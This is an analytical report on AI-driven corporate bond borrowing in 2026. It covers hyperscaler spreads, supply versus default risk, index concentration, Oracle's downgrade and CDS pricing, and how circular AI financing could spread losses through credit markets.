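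Goldman Sachs (2026) asked in June how long high yields could keep spreads from widening. If Treasury yields fell a lot, bonds with narrow spreads would become less attractive to investors who care mainly about total income.

Lenders were becoming stricter about terms as well as price. Brill reports that they wanted faster repayment, more collateral and stronger protection in data-center leases, and preferred completed projects to ones still under construction. Spreads don't reflect these demands, so the cost of borrowing can rise for some AI projects without changing the published averages.

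Amazon looked for different buyers in September by selling its first bonds in pounds, £4.25 billion in four parts. *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale* (Bahceli, 2026) reported final orders of more than £10.65 billion, down from about £12 billion. Final orders were therefore 2.5 times the amount sold, compared with 1.6 times for Amazon's dollar sale in July. The sterling sale was less than a quarter of the size, which helped, and British investors had not already bought Amazon bonds in pounds.

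The $13 billion of convertible bonds that Amazon sold in December mature in January 2030 and pay 0.75% interest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Buyers accept the low rate because the right to convert becomes valuable if Amazon's stock rises by more than 30%. Amazon planned to spend about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit the resulting dilution of existing shareholders. Spread over the life of the bonds, that expense adds about 3.4 percentage points a year to the interest, bringing Amazon's annual cost to roughly 4.2%.

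### How the companies compare

Amazon and Alphabet still borrowed fairly cheaply, while Meta paid noticeably more than its rating would suggest. Meta was rated AA-, only a few steps below the top, when it sold bonds in October 2025, yet its forty-year bonds paid 147 basis points over Treasuries in April. Amazon paid 125 at the same maturity in July, in a sale that Bank of America called the weakest by a hyperscaler since Meta's in October 2025.

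Russell Brownback of BlackRock told Reuters that some AI deals by borrowers with AA ratings had spreads closer to those of BBB debt, the lowest investment-grade category. He didn't name the companies, but Meta's long bonds fit the description well. Lon Erickson of Thornburg said in the same story that Meta and Alphabet consistently paid more than other companies with similar ratings. A fair test of Brownback's comparison would set Meta's forty-year bonds against BBB bonds of the same maturity. Comparing them with the market average spread of around 80 basis points exaggerates the difference, because most bonds in the average mature much sooner.

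Oracle paid considerably more. Its spread had reached 215 basis points by August, according to BCP's *The AI Boom Reaches the Credit Markets*. In November 2025, Quartz had reported a spread of 104 basis points on a five-year Oracle bond, double its level two months earlier. BCP doesn't give a maturity for its figure, so comparing the two gives only a rough measure of the increase. Oracle has a BBB-range rating and a weaker balance sheet than the other hyperscalers, so investors have more reason to worry about whether it can repay.

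*The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that SpaceX's bonds, its first of this kind, were trading at levels comparable to junk bonds by mid-July. In October, lenders expected up to 8.75% on the riskiest part of a $40 billion financing for SpaceX's AI chips, while the highest rate on its June bonds was 6.65%. These are different kinds of debt, so the higher rate doesn't show how far the price of SpaceX's ordinary bonds had fallen.

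### Too many bonds, or doubts about repayment

Portfolio managers interviewed by Reuters in August and September mostly said they were worried about the amount of borrowing, not about default. JPMorgan's strategists also attributed the wider hyperscaler spreads to investors pricing in faster issuance. Many of these people own the bonds or help sell them and have little reason to question repayment publicly, so market prices are a more independent test of whether investors fear default.

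Comparing a company's dollar and euro bonds is the most useful way to separate default risk from oversupply. If investors thought Amazon more likely to default, both should do worse, since Amazon owes the money on both. If there were too many dollar bonds, the dollar ones should do worse than the euro ones. The asset manager PIMCO reported in an August article in Advisor Perspectives (2026) that spreads on Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds had done worse than those on their euro bonds. Hyperscalers' net issuance of bonds eligible for the main indexes was $120 billion in dollars and €22 billion in euros.

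PIMCO also measured the share of each market whose spreads had widened by more than 30 basis points relative to the index in two months. The share in the dollar market had recently reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025, while the share in the euro market had barely moved.

This is good evidence of a supply effect, though dollar and euro bonds have different owners, who may react differently to the same news. The comparison also captures only the difference between the two markets, so it would not show a rise in default risk that widened spreads equally in both.

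Raitano (2025) reported an earlier Goldman Sachs comparison in which bonds in AI-related sectors lagged other non-financial bonds by 70 basis points during 2025. Without the direct AI issuers, the same sectors were 15 basis points ahead. Investors were avoiding those issuers in particular, but the comparison couldn't show whether this was because of supply or risk.

The hyperscalers' debt and earnings make a sharp rise in default risk look unlikely for the group as a whole. Brill calculates that their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. But this measure of earnings leaves out the cost of chips wearing out or becoming obsolete, which is large for an AI company. The group totals also don't show how Oracle differs from the others.

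Credit default swaps (CDS) are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A large supply of new bonds shouldn't directly raise the price of insuring them, so a bond spread well above the CDS price suggests that investors want payment for something besides default risk. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found that the spread on Meta's five-year bonds exceeded the CDS price by up to 37 basis points, while the gap for Oracle changed direction.

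But heavy borrowing can raise CDS prices too, because banks that lend to hyperscalers buy this insurance to stay within their own limits. A higher CDS price may therefore reflect this demand as well as fear of default. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that CDS prices had risen even more than bond spreads for most of the five companies.

A slowdown in AI spending would be a clearer test. Zach Ablon of Goldman Sachs expects that hyperscaler bonds could rally in that case, even if shares in the hyperscalers' suppliers fell, because fewer new bonds would be issued. If investors were mainly worried about repayment, spreads should depend more on why spending slowed. A cut because customers weren't paying for AI would be bad for bondholders, even though the companies would need to borrow less.

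The two explanations also become harder to separate over time, because each new bond adds both to supply today and to what the company must repay later. Supply explains most of the 2026 evidence for Amazon and Alphabet, but for Oracle, doubts about its finances clearly matter as well.

### Whether AI borrowing crowded out others

Crowding out occurs when one group's borrowing leaves less money for others or raises their borrowing costs. In an Apollo post about the year's expected bond sales, Slok asked whether investors who bought more corporate bonds would buy fewer Treasuries, which would push up interest rates generally, or fewer mortgage bonds, which would make home loans more expensive. He expected upward pressure on both interest rates and credit spreads.

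AI bond issuance had not widened other companies' spreads by late November. The strong demand for Aon's bonds in September suggests the opposite effect. Investors who had bought as much AI debt as they wanted still had money to spend, and competed for bonds from other industries. Neil Sutherland of the asset manager Schroders noted that wider technology spreads make the rest of the market look more expensive by comparison. That may eventually draw some investors back to AI bonds, and other companies would then have to pay more to borrow.

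Slok's question about Treasuries remains open after Aon's sale. Companies pay the Treasury yield plus a spread, so a rise in Treasury yields makes their borrowing more expensive even if investors are eager for their bonds. TwentyFour put the thirty-year Treasury yield at 5.25%, about 0.4 percentage points higher than at the start of the year. An insurer or pension fund that needs long-term income can buy either a thirty-year Treasury or a thirty-year Amazon bond. Some buyers of the Amazon bond also sell Treasuries to hedge against rising interest rates, which adds to the downward pressure on Treasury prices.

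AI companies may affect long-term rates more than banks that borrow the same amount. MSCI cites Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas research on how the two groups manage their debt. Banks often use swaps to trade the fixed interest on their bonds for a rate that moves with the market, which offsets the interest-rate risk their bonds add. AI companies tend to keep the fixed rate, so other investors must absorb all of that risk.

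Still, the federal government borrows far more. Ma reported that its deficit was on track to reach $2 trillion in the fiscal year, about eleven times the $182 billion that the five hyperscalers raised in US markets through October. TwentyFour concludes that AI bonds add to the pressure on long-term yields but aren't its source, and considers government deficits, persistent inflation and weaker demand from Japanese investors more important. MSCI expects hyperscaler bonds to compete less directly with Treasuries as their spreads widen, because the two then become less alike.

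Movements over a few days or weeks can't show how large the effect is. Bank of America thought Amazon's July sale helped lift the ten-year Treasury yield by 8 basis points that day, but other news moves yields too. In October the yield fell from 5.31% to 5% in three weeks, just as corporate bond sales were reaching their annual record. AI borrowing may have kept it from falling further, but other forces clearly mattered more. Slok raised the possibility of an effect on mortgages but gave no figures for mortgage spreads, so this remains a hypothesis.

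## How new bonds change bond indexes and the funds that follow them

A bond index is a weighted list of bonds that investors use to measure how a market has done. Some funds promise to match an index, and many others judge their managers against one. When AI companies issue more bonds, their weights in the index rise, and savers in these funds lend more to companies such as Amazon or Oracle without anyone deciding to.

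### Weights that follow debt

In most corporate bond indexes, a bond's weight is its market value (price times amount outstanding) divided by the total market value of all bonds in the index. A company's weight is the sum of its bonds' weights. Because bond prices usually stay fairly close to face value, a company's weight mainly reflects how much it owes, and roughly doubles if its debt doubles.

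A company's weight in a share index depends on its market value, so it rises when investors expect higher profits. Its weight in a bond index rises when it borrows more, even if investors think less of it. Of the five hyperscalers, Oracle had the lowest credit rating at the end of 2025 but the largest weight in the US investment-grade index, 1.0%, according to Apollo's *2026 Credit Outlook* (Cortese, Bittencourt and colleagues, 2026). Alphabet, one of the most valuable companies in the world, had a weight of 0.3% and ranked 67th.

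Index providers usually update their indexes once a month, adding new bonds that meet the rules and dropping those that no longer do, for example because they will mature within a year. Suppose a fund with $7.5 billion of assets follows a $7.5 trillion index, and Amazon sells $25 billion of bonds. Once added, those bonds make up 0.33% of the index, so the fund needs about $25 million of them. It can pay with interest, money from repaid bonds or new money from savers, and otherwise has to sell a little of everything else it holds. The fund has to buy even if its manager thinks the spread is too low. Most bond index funds hold only a sample of the bonds in their index, so they can choose among Amazon's bonds, but they have to keep the total close to Amazon's weight in the index.

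The purchases that index funds must make can be small. Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes* names two main exchange-traded funds that follow the $7.5 trillion Bloomberg US Corporate Index. Together they hold $3.8 billion, so they would need to buy only about $13 million of a $25 billion Amazon bond sale. Much more money follows broader indexes that mix corporate and government bonds. Active managers also have a reason to buy, because a manager who owns no Amazon bonds will lag the index if those bonds do well.

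### Half of the new debt, about a seventh of the total

Adding Apollo's figures for early 2026 to JPMorgan's from October 2025 raises AI's share of outstanding bonds only from 14% to about 15%. This is only an illustration, because the two sources may count different companies.

The starting point is the $1.2 trillion of AI-linked debt that Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025) reported, in a market of about $8,570 billion. With Apollo's $140 billion of AI debt and $146 billion of other debt, the share becomes:

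(1,200 + 140) ÷ (8,570 + 286) = 15.1%

The share rises by only 1.1 percentage points because the new debt is just 3.2% of the enlarged market. The general rule is:

change in share = (share of new debt − share of old debt) × new debt as a fraction of the enlarged market

Here that is (49% − 14%) × 3.2%, or 1.1 points.

If Apollo left out banks and other financial companies, their new debt must be added to the calculation. ING puts their net issuance at about $232 billion from January through May. Including it lowers the result to 14.7%, so the doubt about Apollo's total affects this result much less than it affects the 49%.

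Large changes in the market's makeup would take years. If the market kept growing about 9% a year and AI companies kept supplying 49% of the growth, their share of the market would reach about 26% after five years.

The published figures for mid-2026 are close to the illustration. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Debt Now 15% of Corporate Bond Market, Creating New Concentration Risk* (2026) cited a Morningstar podcast in May for a share of roughly 15%, and Eufinger and Sakasai also estimated about 15%. The podcast's figure is weak confirmation because it may be JPMorgan's 14% from the previous October, rounded up. The same article also reports that AI debt had overtaken the largest banks, which JPMorgan had found that October.

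Vontobel expected about $1.5 trillion of AI and data-center bonds over five years, which would make AI 15% to 20% of most corporate bond indexes, Quartz reported. Those new bonds alone would be about 15% of a $10 trillion index, so Vontobel probably wasn't counting the older debt of companies such as Apple and Duke Energy as AI-related. Its forecast is therefore probably not directly comparable with JPMorgan's 14%.

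### The five hyperscalers' weight

The five hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade index rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026, according to Slok's *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* (2026). The investment consultancy bfinance estimates a similar rise in the Bloomberg US Corporate Index, from 2.67% at the end of 2024 to 4.85%, as cited in Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*. The earlier starting date makes little difference because the companies sold few bonds in the first half of 2025.

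Hedgeweek published its article on 30 November 2026, but the 4.85% figure probably predates the $50 billion of dollar bonds that four of the companies sold around the start of November. Those bonds would add about 0.6 percentage points.

The five companies' bonds in the index grew from roughly $180 billion to $365 billion. The whole index grew by about $700 billion over a similar period, so the five supplied about a quarter of its growth, although they made up less than 3% of it at the start. Their share of growth was well above their share of gross issuance, which Vanguard put at 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026, because they had few old bonds to repay.

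Slok expects the hyperscalers' weight to approach 10% by 2030. In January, Cortese and colleagues had published a lower projection, which assumed that the hyperscalers would pay for 20% of their 2026–2029 capital expenditure with investment-grade bonds and that the rest of the index would grow by 5% a year.

| Issuer | Weight, December 2025 | Projected weight, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.7% | 1.6% |
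| Meta | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Microsoft | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Oracle | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Alphabet | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| **Five hyperscalers** | **3.0%** | **6.8%** |
| **Six largest US banks** | **8.8%** | **8.4%** |

The starting weights look slightly low. The companies sold about $80 billion of dollar bonds from September through November 2025, more than 1% of the index, and some of them may be missing from the December figures. Even so, Alphabet had already risen a long way since the start of 2025, when Apollo (2025) ranked it 212th among issuers.

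Some issuers reached their projected 2030 weights within months. By August 2026, Amazon was the fifth-largest issuer in the Bloomberg index at 1.4%, and Oracle, at 1.3%, had already passed its projected weight.

The January projection now looks too low mainly because spending forecasts have risen. It used forecasts of about $2.7 trillion of capital expenditure over the four years. By the end of July, the consensus for the same years had reached $4.2 trillion, according to the Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer. Twenty percent of that is about $840 billion of bonds, which would bring the hyperscalers' weight to roughly 9% to 11%, depending on the index's starting size. The January method now produces a similar result to Slok's August estimate, though his may rest on different assumptions.

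The 20% assumption may be too low, at least for the early years, because the companies' dollar bond sales equaled about a quarter of their capital expenditure in 2026. But Brill expects their combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If so, they could need to borrow less from 2028, and their weight would rise more slowly or stop rising.

### Technology compared with banks

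JPMorgan found that AI-linked companies had overtaken US banks as the largest part of the investment-grade market, while Bloomberg's index data show technology at about half the size of banking. Both can be correct because they group companies differently. JPMorgan counted utilities and equipment makers as AI-linked and compared the group with US banks alone. Bloomberg's technology sector excludes utilities, and its banking sector includes foreign banks that borrow in dollars, such as HSBC.

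Technology bonds in the Bloomberg index had a market value of $805 billion in August 2026, or 10.7% of the total. Chief Investment Officer also gives technology's value as $1.65 trillion, in a sentence saying the sector is half the size of banking. That must be the figure for banks, since $805 billion is about half of it. Banks would then make up 22% of the index, down from about 23% at the end of 2024. The market value of bank bonds grew by 6.1%, compared with 27.8% for technology bonds and 10.3% for the whole index.

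These figures fit those of the brokerage LPL Financial, where Gillum's *AI's New Frontier* puts technology at around 10% of the index, up from 9% in 2024. *The high-grade credit opportunity from AI* (2026), from the asset manager RBC BlueBay, describes a much steeper rise, from 3% in 2024 to an estimated 12% by the end of 2026. The 3% is close to the weight of the five hyperscalers alone, so RBC BlueBay may have counted only that group for 2024 and the whole technology sector for 2026.

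Technology made up less than 2% of the investment-grade market in 2005, the Miami Herald reported, citing J.P. Morgan Asset Management data. Much of the rise to 10% since then came before the AI boom, which has added less than two percentage points since 2024.

Technology has a smaller weight in broader indexes. Corporate bonds make up only 24% of the Bloomberg Aggregate, the usual benchmark for funds that buy the whole US bond market, so Gillum calculates that technology makes up less than 2.5% of it. Preston Peacock of the index provider ICE told *Chief Investment Officer* that technology was about 4.5% of the company's global index of investment-grade and high-yield bonds. He considers this far too little to change how people think about investing in corporate bonds.

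### Limits on exposure to one company

An index fund buys more of a company's debt as the company's weight in the index rises, but investors with a limit on each borrower have to stop when they reach it. A fund with a 2% limit that holds Amazon at its 1.4% index weight can add only 0.6 percentage points more. If Amazon's index weight passed 2%, the fund would have to hold a smaller share of Amazon debt than the index does.

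Bonds from separate financing companies use up these limits faster. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that some institutions were nearing their limits once they added the debt of data-center vehicles to that of the technology companies behind them, KSL reported. The $27 billion of bonds for Meta's Louisiana data center equals almost 0.4% of the Bloomberg index. An investor who holds those bonds in proportion to the index has that much more exposure to Meta than their holdings of Meta's own bonds show.

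Slok says public markets may absorb less than $1 trillion of additional AI debt through 2030 because of limits on concentration and ratings. If he is right, there is little room to exceed the 10% projection, since the $840 billion of hyperscaler bonds in the updated calculation would use most of that capacity, even without counting borrowing by chip makers, utilities or data-center developers.

### Longer bonds and interest-rate risk

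Hyperscalers sell unusually long bonds, so their share of an index's interest-rate risk is larger than their weight. Duration measures this risk. A bond with a duration of eight years loses about 8% of its price if its yield rises by one percentage point. Hedgeweek gives an average duration of 8.4 years for hyperscaler bonds and 6.4 years for the whole index. Their share of the index's interest-rate risk is therefore:

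4.85% × 8.4 ÷ 6.4 = 6.4%

That nearly matches the 6.3% that Hedgeweek reports, up from 3.6% at the end of 2024.

The effect on the whole index is very small. If the hyperscalers' weight had stayed at 2.67% and durations were unchanged, the index's duration would be about 0.05 years shorter. A one-percentage-point rise in yields therefore costs an index investor about 0.05% more, or $5 on $10,000. Nick Gendron, who runs Bloomberg's bond index products, also said that AI issuance had barely changed the index's duration, average maturity or yield.

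RBC BlueBay found that the share of AI-related debt with more than ten years to maturity was almost double the share in the broader market. Long bonds were relatively scarce at the start of 2026, but Brill writes that heavy borrowing by technology companies and for acquisitions had changed that by November. A life insurer that needs thirty-year income therefore had more bonds to choose from, though more of them came from the same few companies.

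### The same companies in shares and bonds

Many people own bonds partly because they expect them to hold up when shares fall. In the Vanguard commentary *Economics and markets*, Baynes (2026) points out that the AI companies that dominate US share returns are now also becoming important in the bond market. Cortese and colleagues go further, arguing that investments in online advertising, cloud services, chips and data-center property may amount to a single bet on AI.

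A typical investor's exposure to AI is still nearly all in shares. In a portfolio with 60% in an S&P 500 fund and 40% in a fund that follows the Bloomberg Aggregate, the ten largest S&P 500 companies, most of them closely tied to AI, make up 23% of the portfolio (39% of the S&P 500). Hyperscaler bonds make up about 0.5% of the portfolio. They are 4.8% of the Aggregate's corporate bonds, which are 24% of the index, so they are about 1.2% of the Aggregate.

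The possible losses differ even more. If those ten shares fell by 20%, the portfolio would lose 4.7%. If spreads on every hyperscaler bond widened by one percentage point, far more than they did in 2026, the bonds would lose about 8% and the portfolio about 0.04%. Even if all the bond money were in the corporate index, the portfolio would lose about 0.16%.

These figures leave out bonds of other companies that depend on AI spending. Brian Barnhurst of PGIM Fixed Income told Chief Investment Officer that AI debt ties together sectors such as semiconductors and utilities. In an earlier Chief Investment Officer article, Brill said that banks, utilities and industrial companies were benefiting from the construction boom, and that nobody really knew how creditworthy they would look without it. This indirect exposure to AI spending could well be larger than the hyperscalers' weight, but it is hard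 to measure.

Altaf Kassam, whose Reuters column Hedgeweek summarizes, adds that shares and bonds have moved in the same direction more often since inflation surged in 2021 and 2022. That makes all bonds, including Treasuries, less protective when shares fall, and AI borrowing isn't the main reason. Slok suggests diversifying into European private credit, sports financing and hybrid credit. Ordinary government bonds would also reduce a portfolio's exposure to AI companies, though not to a general rise in interest rates.

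### Smaller markets

A bond sale that would have little effect on the US index can noticeably change a smaller one. Alphabet's and Amazon's Swiss franc bonds already make up around 3.5% of the Swiss corporate index, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI*. The two companies had about 6 billion francs outstanding in a market of just over 160 billion. They would need more than $260 billion of bonds to reach the same weight in the $7.5 trillion US index.

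Amazon and Alphabet had together sold C$28.5 billion of bonds in Canada by late November 2026, a large sum for a market much smaller than the US one. Canadian index funds have to buy these bonds only if their index includes foreign companies, and some domestic indexes don't.

The euro bond market is larger, so the weights are lower. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank blog post from August, put the five hyperscalers at slightly over 1% of the main euro corporate bond indexes, with about €40 billion outstanding. As in the US, their share of new borrowing was much higher, at just under 10% of new euro bonds from non-financial companies. Technology's overall weight in Morningstar's eurozone index also rose slowly, from 3.97% at the end of 2025 to 4.82%.

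Hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the growth in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, with strong demand from pension funds and insurers. Duquerroy and colleagues describe three ways this could hurt other borrowers. Heavy supply could push up the spreads of similarly rated companies, investors near their portfolio limits could sell other bonds to make room, and index funds would have to shift money towards the hyperscalers as their index weights rose.

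So far they have found little sign of this. Demand for hyperscalers' new euro bonds weakened after the middle of the year, but orders for euro area companies' bonds stayed strong. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as a hyperscaler, which may have helped keep their orders high. Working around those days was inconvenient, but the companies could still borrow.

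### Better ratings and less weight in banks

The new bonds also have advantages for an index investor. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have higher ratings than most companies in the US index, whose average is around A- or BBB+. Most hyperscalers have debt of 0.4 to 0.7 times their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, compared with just under three times for the broader market, according to M&G Investments figures reported by Quartz. Their bonds also reduce index funds' exposure to a banking crisis by lowering the weight of banks, which make up 22% of the Bloomberg index, a much larger share than the hyperscalers.

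In the US, average quality rises as little as duration does. The five hyperscalers raise the index's average rating by about an eighth of a step, if each step on the rating scale counts equally. Oracle, which is rated below the index average, makes up more than a quarter of their combined weight.

The benefit could eventually be greater in Europe. Most corporate borrowers there are rated between A and BBB, and technology has only about a third of the weight it has in comparable US indexes. Duquerroy and colleagues conclude that hyperscalers give European investors more highly rated bonds, more long maturities and more exposure to technology. They also warn that the ratings may rely on forecasts of revenue and debt that turn out to be wrong.

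High ratings also concentrate AI debt in the part of the market where investors look for safety. AI-linked issuers, including Nvidia, make up 34.6% of Bloomberg's index of AA-rated corporate bonds, up from 0.6% in 2020, according to MetLife Investment Management estimates reported by Hedgeweek. This matters to company pension plans even if they own none of the bonds, because many use AA yields to calculate what their future payments are worth today. A lower yield raises the calculated value of those payments.

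If the AI bonds yield 0.3 percentage points more than other AA bonds, they raise the average AA yield by about 0.1 points. If downgrades removed all of them from the index, the average would fall by that amount, and the reported value of a pension plan's obligations would rise by about $12 million, assuming obligations of $1 billion with a duration of twelve years. This is an extreme case because every AI issuer would have to lose its AA rating, but a downgrade of one large issuer would have a smaller effect in the same direction.

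## How losses on AI could spread through credit markets

Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December 2026, after reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose to a record the same day, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. The news lowered the value of Oracle's debt, even though OpenAI owes nothing on it, because OpenAI accounts for nearly half of the future revenue that customers have promised Oracle. Oracle has also borrowed to build data centers that OpenAI is supposed to pay for.

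### From weak AI revenue to losses on bonds

Suppose businesses spend much less on AI than a cloud company expected. The company's cash flow weakens, but it still has to pay for the chips it has ordered and the buildings it has leased, so it borrows more. Rating agencies compare its debt with its earnings and cut its rating if the ratio stays high. Investors then demand a wider spread, which lowers the price of its existing bonds. Prices fall further when some bondholders have to sell, either because their rules forbid low-rated bonds or because they bought with borrowed money and their lenders want it back.

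The process can stop at any step. A company with large profits from other businesses can build less, so it needs to sell fewer new bonds. That protects its own bondholders but reduces revenue for chip makers, builders and power companies, many of which have borrowed too.

Bond prices often fall before a downgrade, because investors trade every day while rating agencies wait for evidence that a problem will last. The price of insuring Oracle's debt reached 198 basis points in March 2026 (赵, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*), more than three months before S&P cut the company's rating.

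How much a wider spread costs bondholders depends mostly on the time left to maturity. Take two bonds with a face value of $1,000 and a 6% coupon, one due in five years and the other in thirty. Both trade at face value until spreads widen by 100 basis points. If Treasury yields don't change, buyers now want 7%. Each bond pays $10 a year less than they want, so its price falls by the present value of $10 a year until maturity. With n years left:

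loss = $10 × (1 − 1.07⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.07

| | 5-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Price before | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Price after | $959 | $876 |
| Loss | 4.1% | 12.4% |
| Interest needed to make up the loss | About 8 months | About 2 years |

The company hasn't missed a payment in either case. An investor who keeps the bond to maturity still receives all the interest and the full $1,000, as long as the company can pay. Only an investor who sells makes the loss permanent, but a fund has to report it at once even if it doesn't sell.

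In a default, by contrast, bondholders don't receive all the money they were promised. Traders commonly assume that holders of an ordinary unsecured bond recover about 40% of its face value after a default, which would mean a loss of about $600 on either bond. Maturity greatly affects the loss from wider spreads but has very little effect on the loss from a default next year.

Long bonds also protect the company that sells them, because its interest cost is fixed and it has less debt to refinance in a bad year. A wider spread affects only its new borrowing. The hyperscalers' preference for long maturities therefore makes defaults less likely, though it also makes large price falls more likely.

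### Oracle, one step above junk

S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July 2026. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the cut to $250 billion of spending on AI data centers. According to 赵, S&P said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle needed to spend up front.

Oracle has huge orders but hasn't yet received the cash from them. The headline of *Кредитный риск Oracle вырос до максимума почти 18 лет* (Darth Sahara, 2026) lists $638 billion in orders and a "loss" of $23.7 billion. The "loss" is almost certainly negative free cash flow, since Oracle reports accounting profits while spending more cash than it takes in.

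According to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), Oracle's orders had grown to $664 billion by November, and about 45% of them, or roughly $300 billion, depended on OpenAI. OpenAI is itself losing money. Oracle also had $135 billion of debt and about $300 billion of binding leases and equipment contracts. If OpenAI paid for only half of what it ordered and Oracle couldn't find other customers for the data centers, Oracle would lose about $150 billion of expected revenue but would still owe its landlords and suppliers.

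Dubitsky, who has predicted since 2025 that Oracle will fall to junk, calculates its leverage at 9.3 times, compared with the 3 times appropriate for an investment-grade company, and thinks its rating is six steps too high. That ratio depends heavily on how much of the $300 billion he counts as debt. Leases are real obligations, but Oracle will pay them over many years and can earn revenue from the buildings in the meantime. Counting only ordinary debt gives a much lower ratio. The right figure lies somewhere between the two, depending on OpenAI.

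CDS prices give a rough estimate of how likely investors think a default is. If they expect to recover 40% of face value, then:

yearly chance of default ≈ CDS price ÷ (1 − 0.4)

| Date | Five-year CDS price | Implied chance of default per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under 60 bp | Under 1% | Under 5% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 198 bp | 3.3% | 15% |
| 12 November 2026 | About 300 bp | 5% | 22% |
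| 4 December 2026 | 385 bp | 6.4% | 27% |

These percentages are probably too high, because sellers of the insurance want to earn a profit and demand from banks that lend to Oracle also raises the price. The July price is from ICE and the December price is from Markit, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). But the increase over the year is far too large for the change of provider to explain.

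Oracle's bond prices imply a similar level of credit risk to its CDS. Its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December, roughly 3.5 percentage points more than Treasuries if Treasury yields were still near 5%. A five-year bond with a 5% coupon would trade at about 86 cents on the dollar at that yield. An excess supply of bonds can't be the main explanation for the high yield when bond and CDS pricing are this close.

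### What a downgrade to junk would do

If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, it would become a very large "fallen angel", as traders call companies downgraded in this way. In July it had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index, more than any other company outside finance, Zhao reported. The US high-yield market is about $1.5 trillion, so Oracle would make up around 7% of it after a downgrade. High-yield funds would have to find the money to buy its bonds, perhaps by selling those of other companies.

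One more cut by S&P wouldn't necessarily remove Oracle from Bloomberg's investment-grade index, which uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Oracle would still qualify with a BB+ from S&P and BBB- ratings from Moody's and Fitch. If a second agency cut Oracle to junk, index funds would have to sell at the next monthly update. Many insurers and active funds would have more time, but insurers generally have to hold more capital against junk bonds, which gives them a reason to sell too.

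Much of the price drop that a downgrade of Oracle would cause may already have happened. Its bonds traded like high-yield debt before any agency rated them that way, and the investors most worried about a downgrade have had months to sell. High-yield funds may also welcome such a large borrower if the yield is high enough. The greatest danger would be a downgrade when many other AI borrowers were in trouble, because the same funds would then have to buy several companies' bonds at once.

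An index fund's direct loss would be modest even if Oracle defaulted. Oracle's bonds made up about 1.3% of the index by market value in August. If they lost 60% of that value, the fund would lose about 0.8%, much less than a year's interest. The wider market would suffer real damage only if many borrowers failed together, or if investors sold the bonds of healthy companies as well.

### Why AI companies could fail together

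Suppliers finance many of their AI customers. A cloud company or chip maker invests in an AI developer, which promises to buy that company's computing power or chips. The developer may borrow more to keep its promise. In the IMF blog post *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reported that 14 such deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. In return, the companies that received the money promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue.

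Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which borrows another $20 billion and promises to buy $45 billion of computing power. If the developer sells less AI than it expected, the cloud company's stake loses value and its future revenue shrinks. The developer's debt also becomes riskier, and the cloud company may have guaranteed some of it. Jason Wu of the IMF warned of a "triple whammy" from these deals (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

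A supplier can have good reasons to finance a customer's order. It may understand a young customer's prospects better than a bank does, and the customer may use the equipment to earn revenue from outsiders. But orders paid for with the supplier's own money are weaker evidence of demand than orders paid for by people who use AI. Investors who treat them as independent evidence will lend too much.

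Several lenders can also rely on the same future payment. If OpenAI pays Oracle $10 billion for a year's computing power, Oracle can use part of it to rent a data center, whose owner uses the rent to pay interest to lenders. Oracle's bondholders, the data center's lenders and OpenAI's investors all need OpenAI to earn enough, even though their investments may seem separate. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for Oracle's Jupiter data center in New Mexico traded at about 90 cents on the dollar in November.

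When borrowers depend on the same customer, large losses become more likely even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose an investor lends to ten companies, each with a 5% chance of defaulting in a year. If their risks are unrelated, the chance that at least five default is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten depend on one customer with a 5% chance of failing, and default only if it fails, the chance that all ten default is 1 in 20. Real AI borrowers are somewhere in between, and ratings of single companies don't show how closely their risks are linked.

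Guarantees also tie weaker companies' debts to stronger companies, which can make risky loans look safe. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* describes a rating agency's concern that investment-grade companies are guaranteeing the debts of speculative or unrated ones. The agency has started to adjust its measure of hyperscalers' debt to reflect these obligations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that Nvidia has supported so many companies in the AI supply chain that people worry about a "Bank of Nvidia".

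### Debt outside the bond totals

Companies often rent AI data centers instead of buying them. When a company signs a lease for a building still under construction, accounting rules usually don't require it to record a liability until it can start using the building. Until then, the commitment appears in the notes to its accounts but not in its reported debt.

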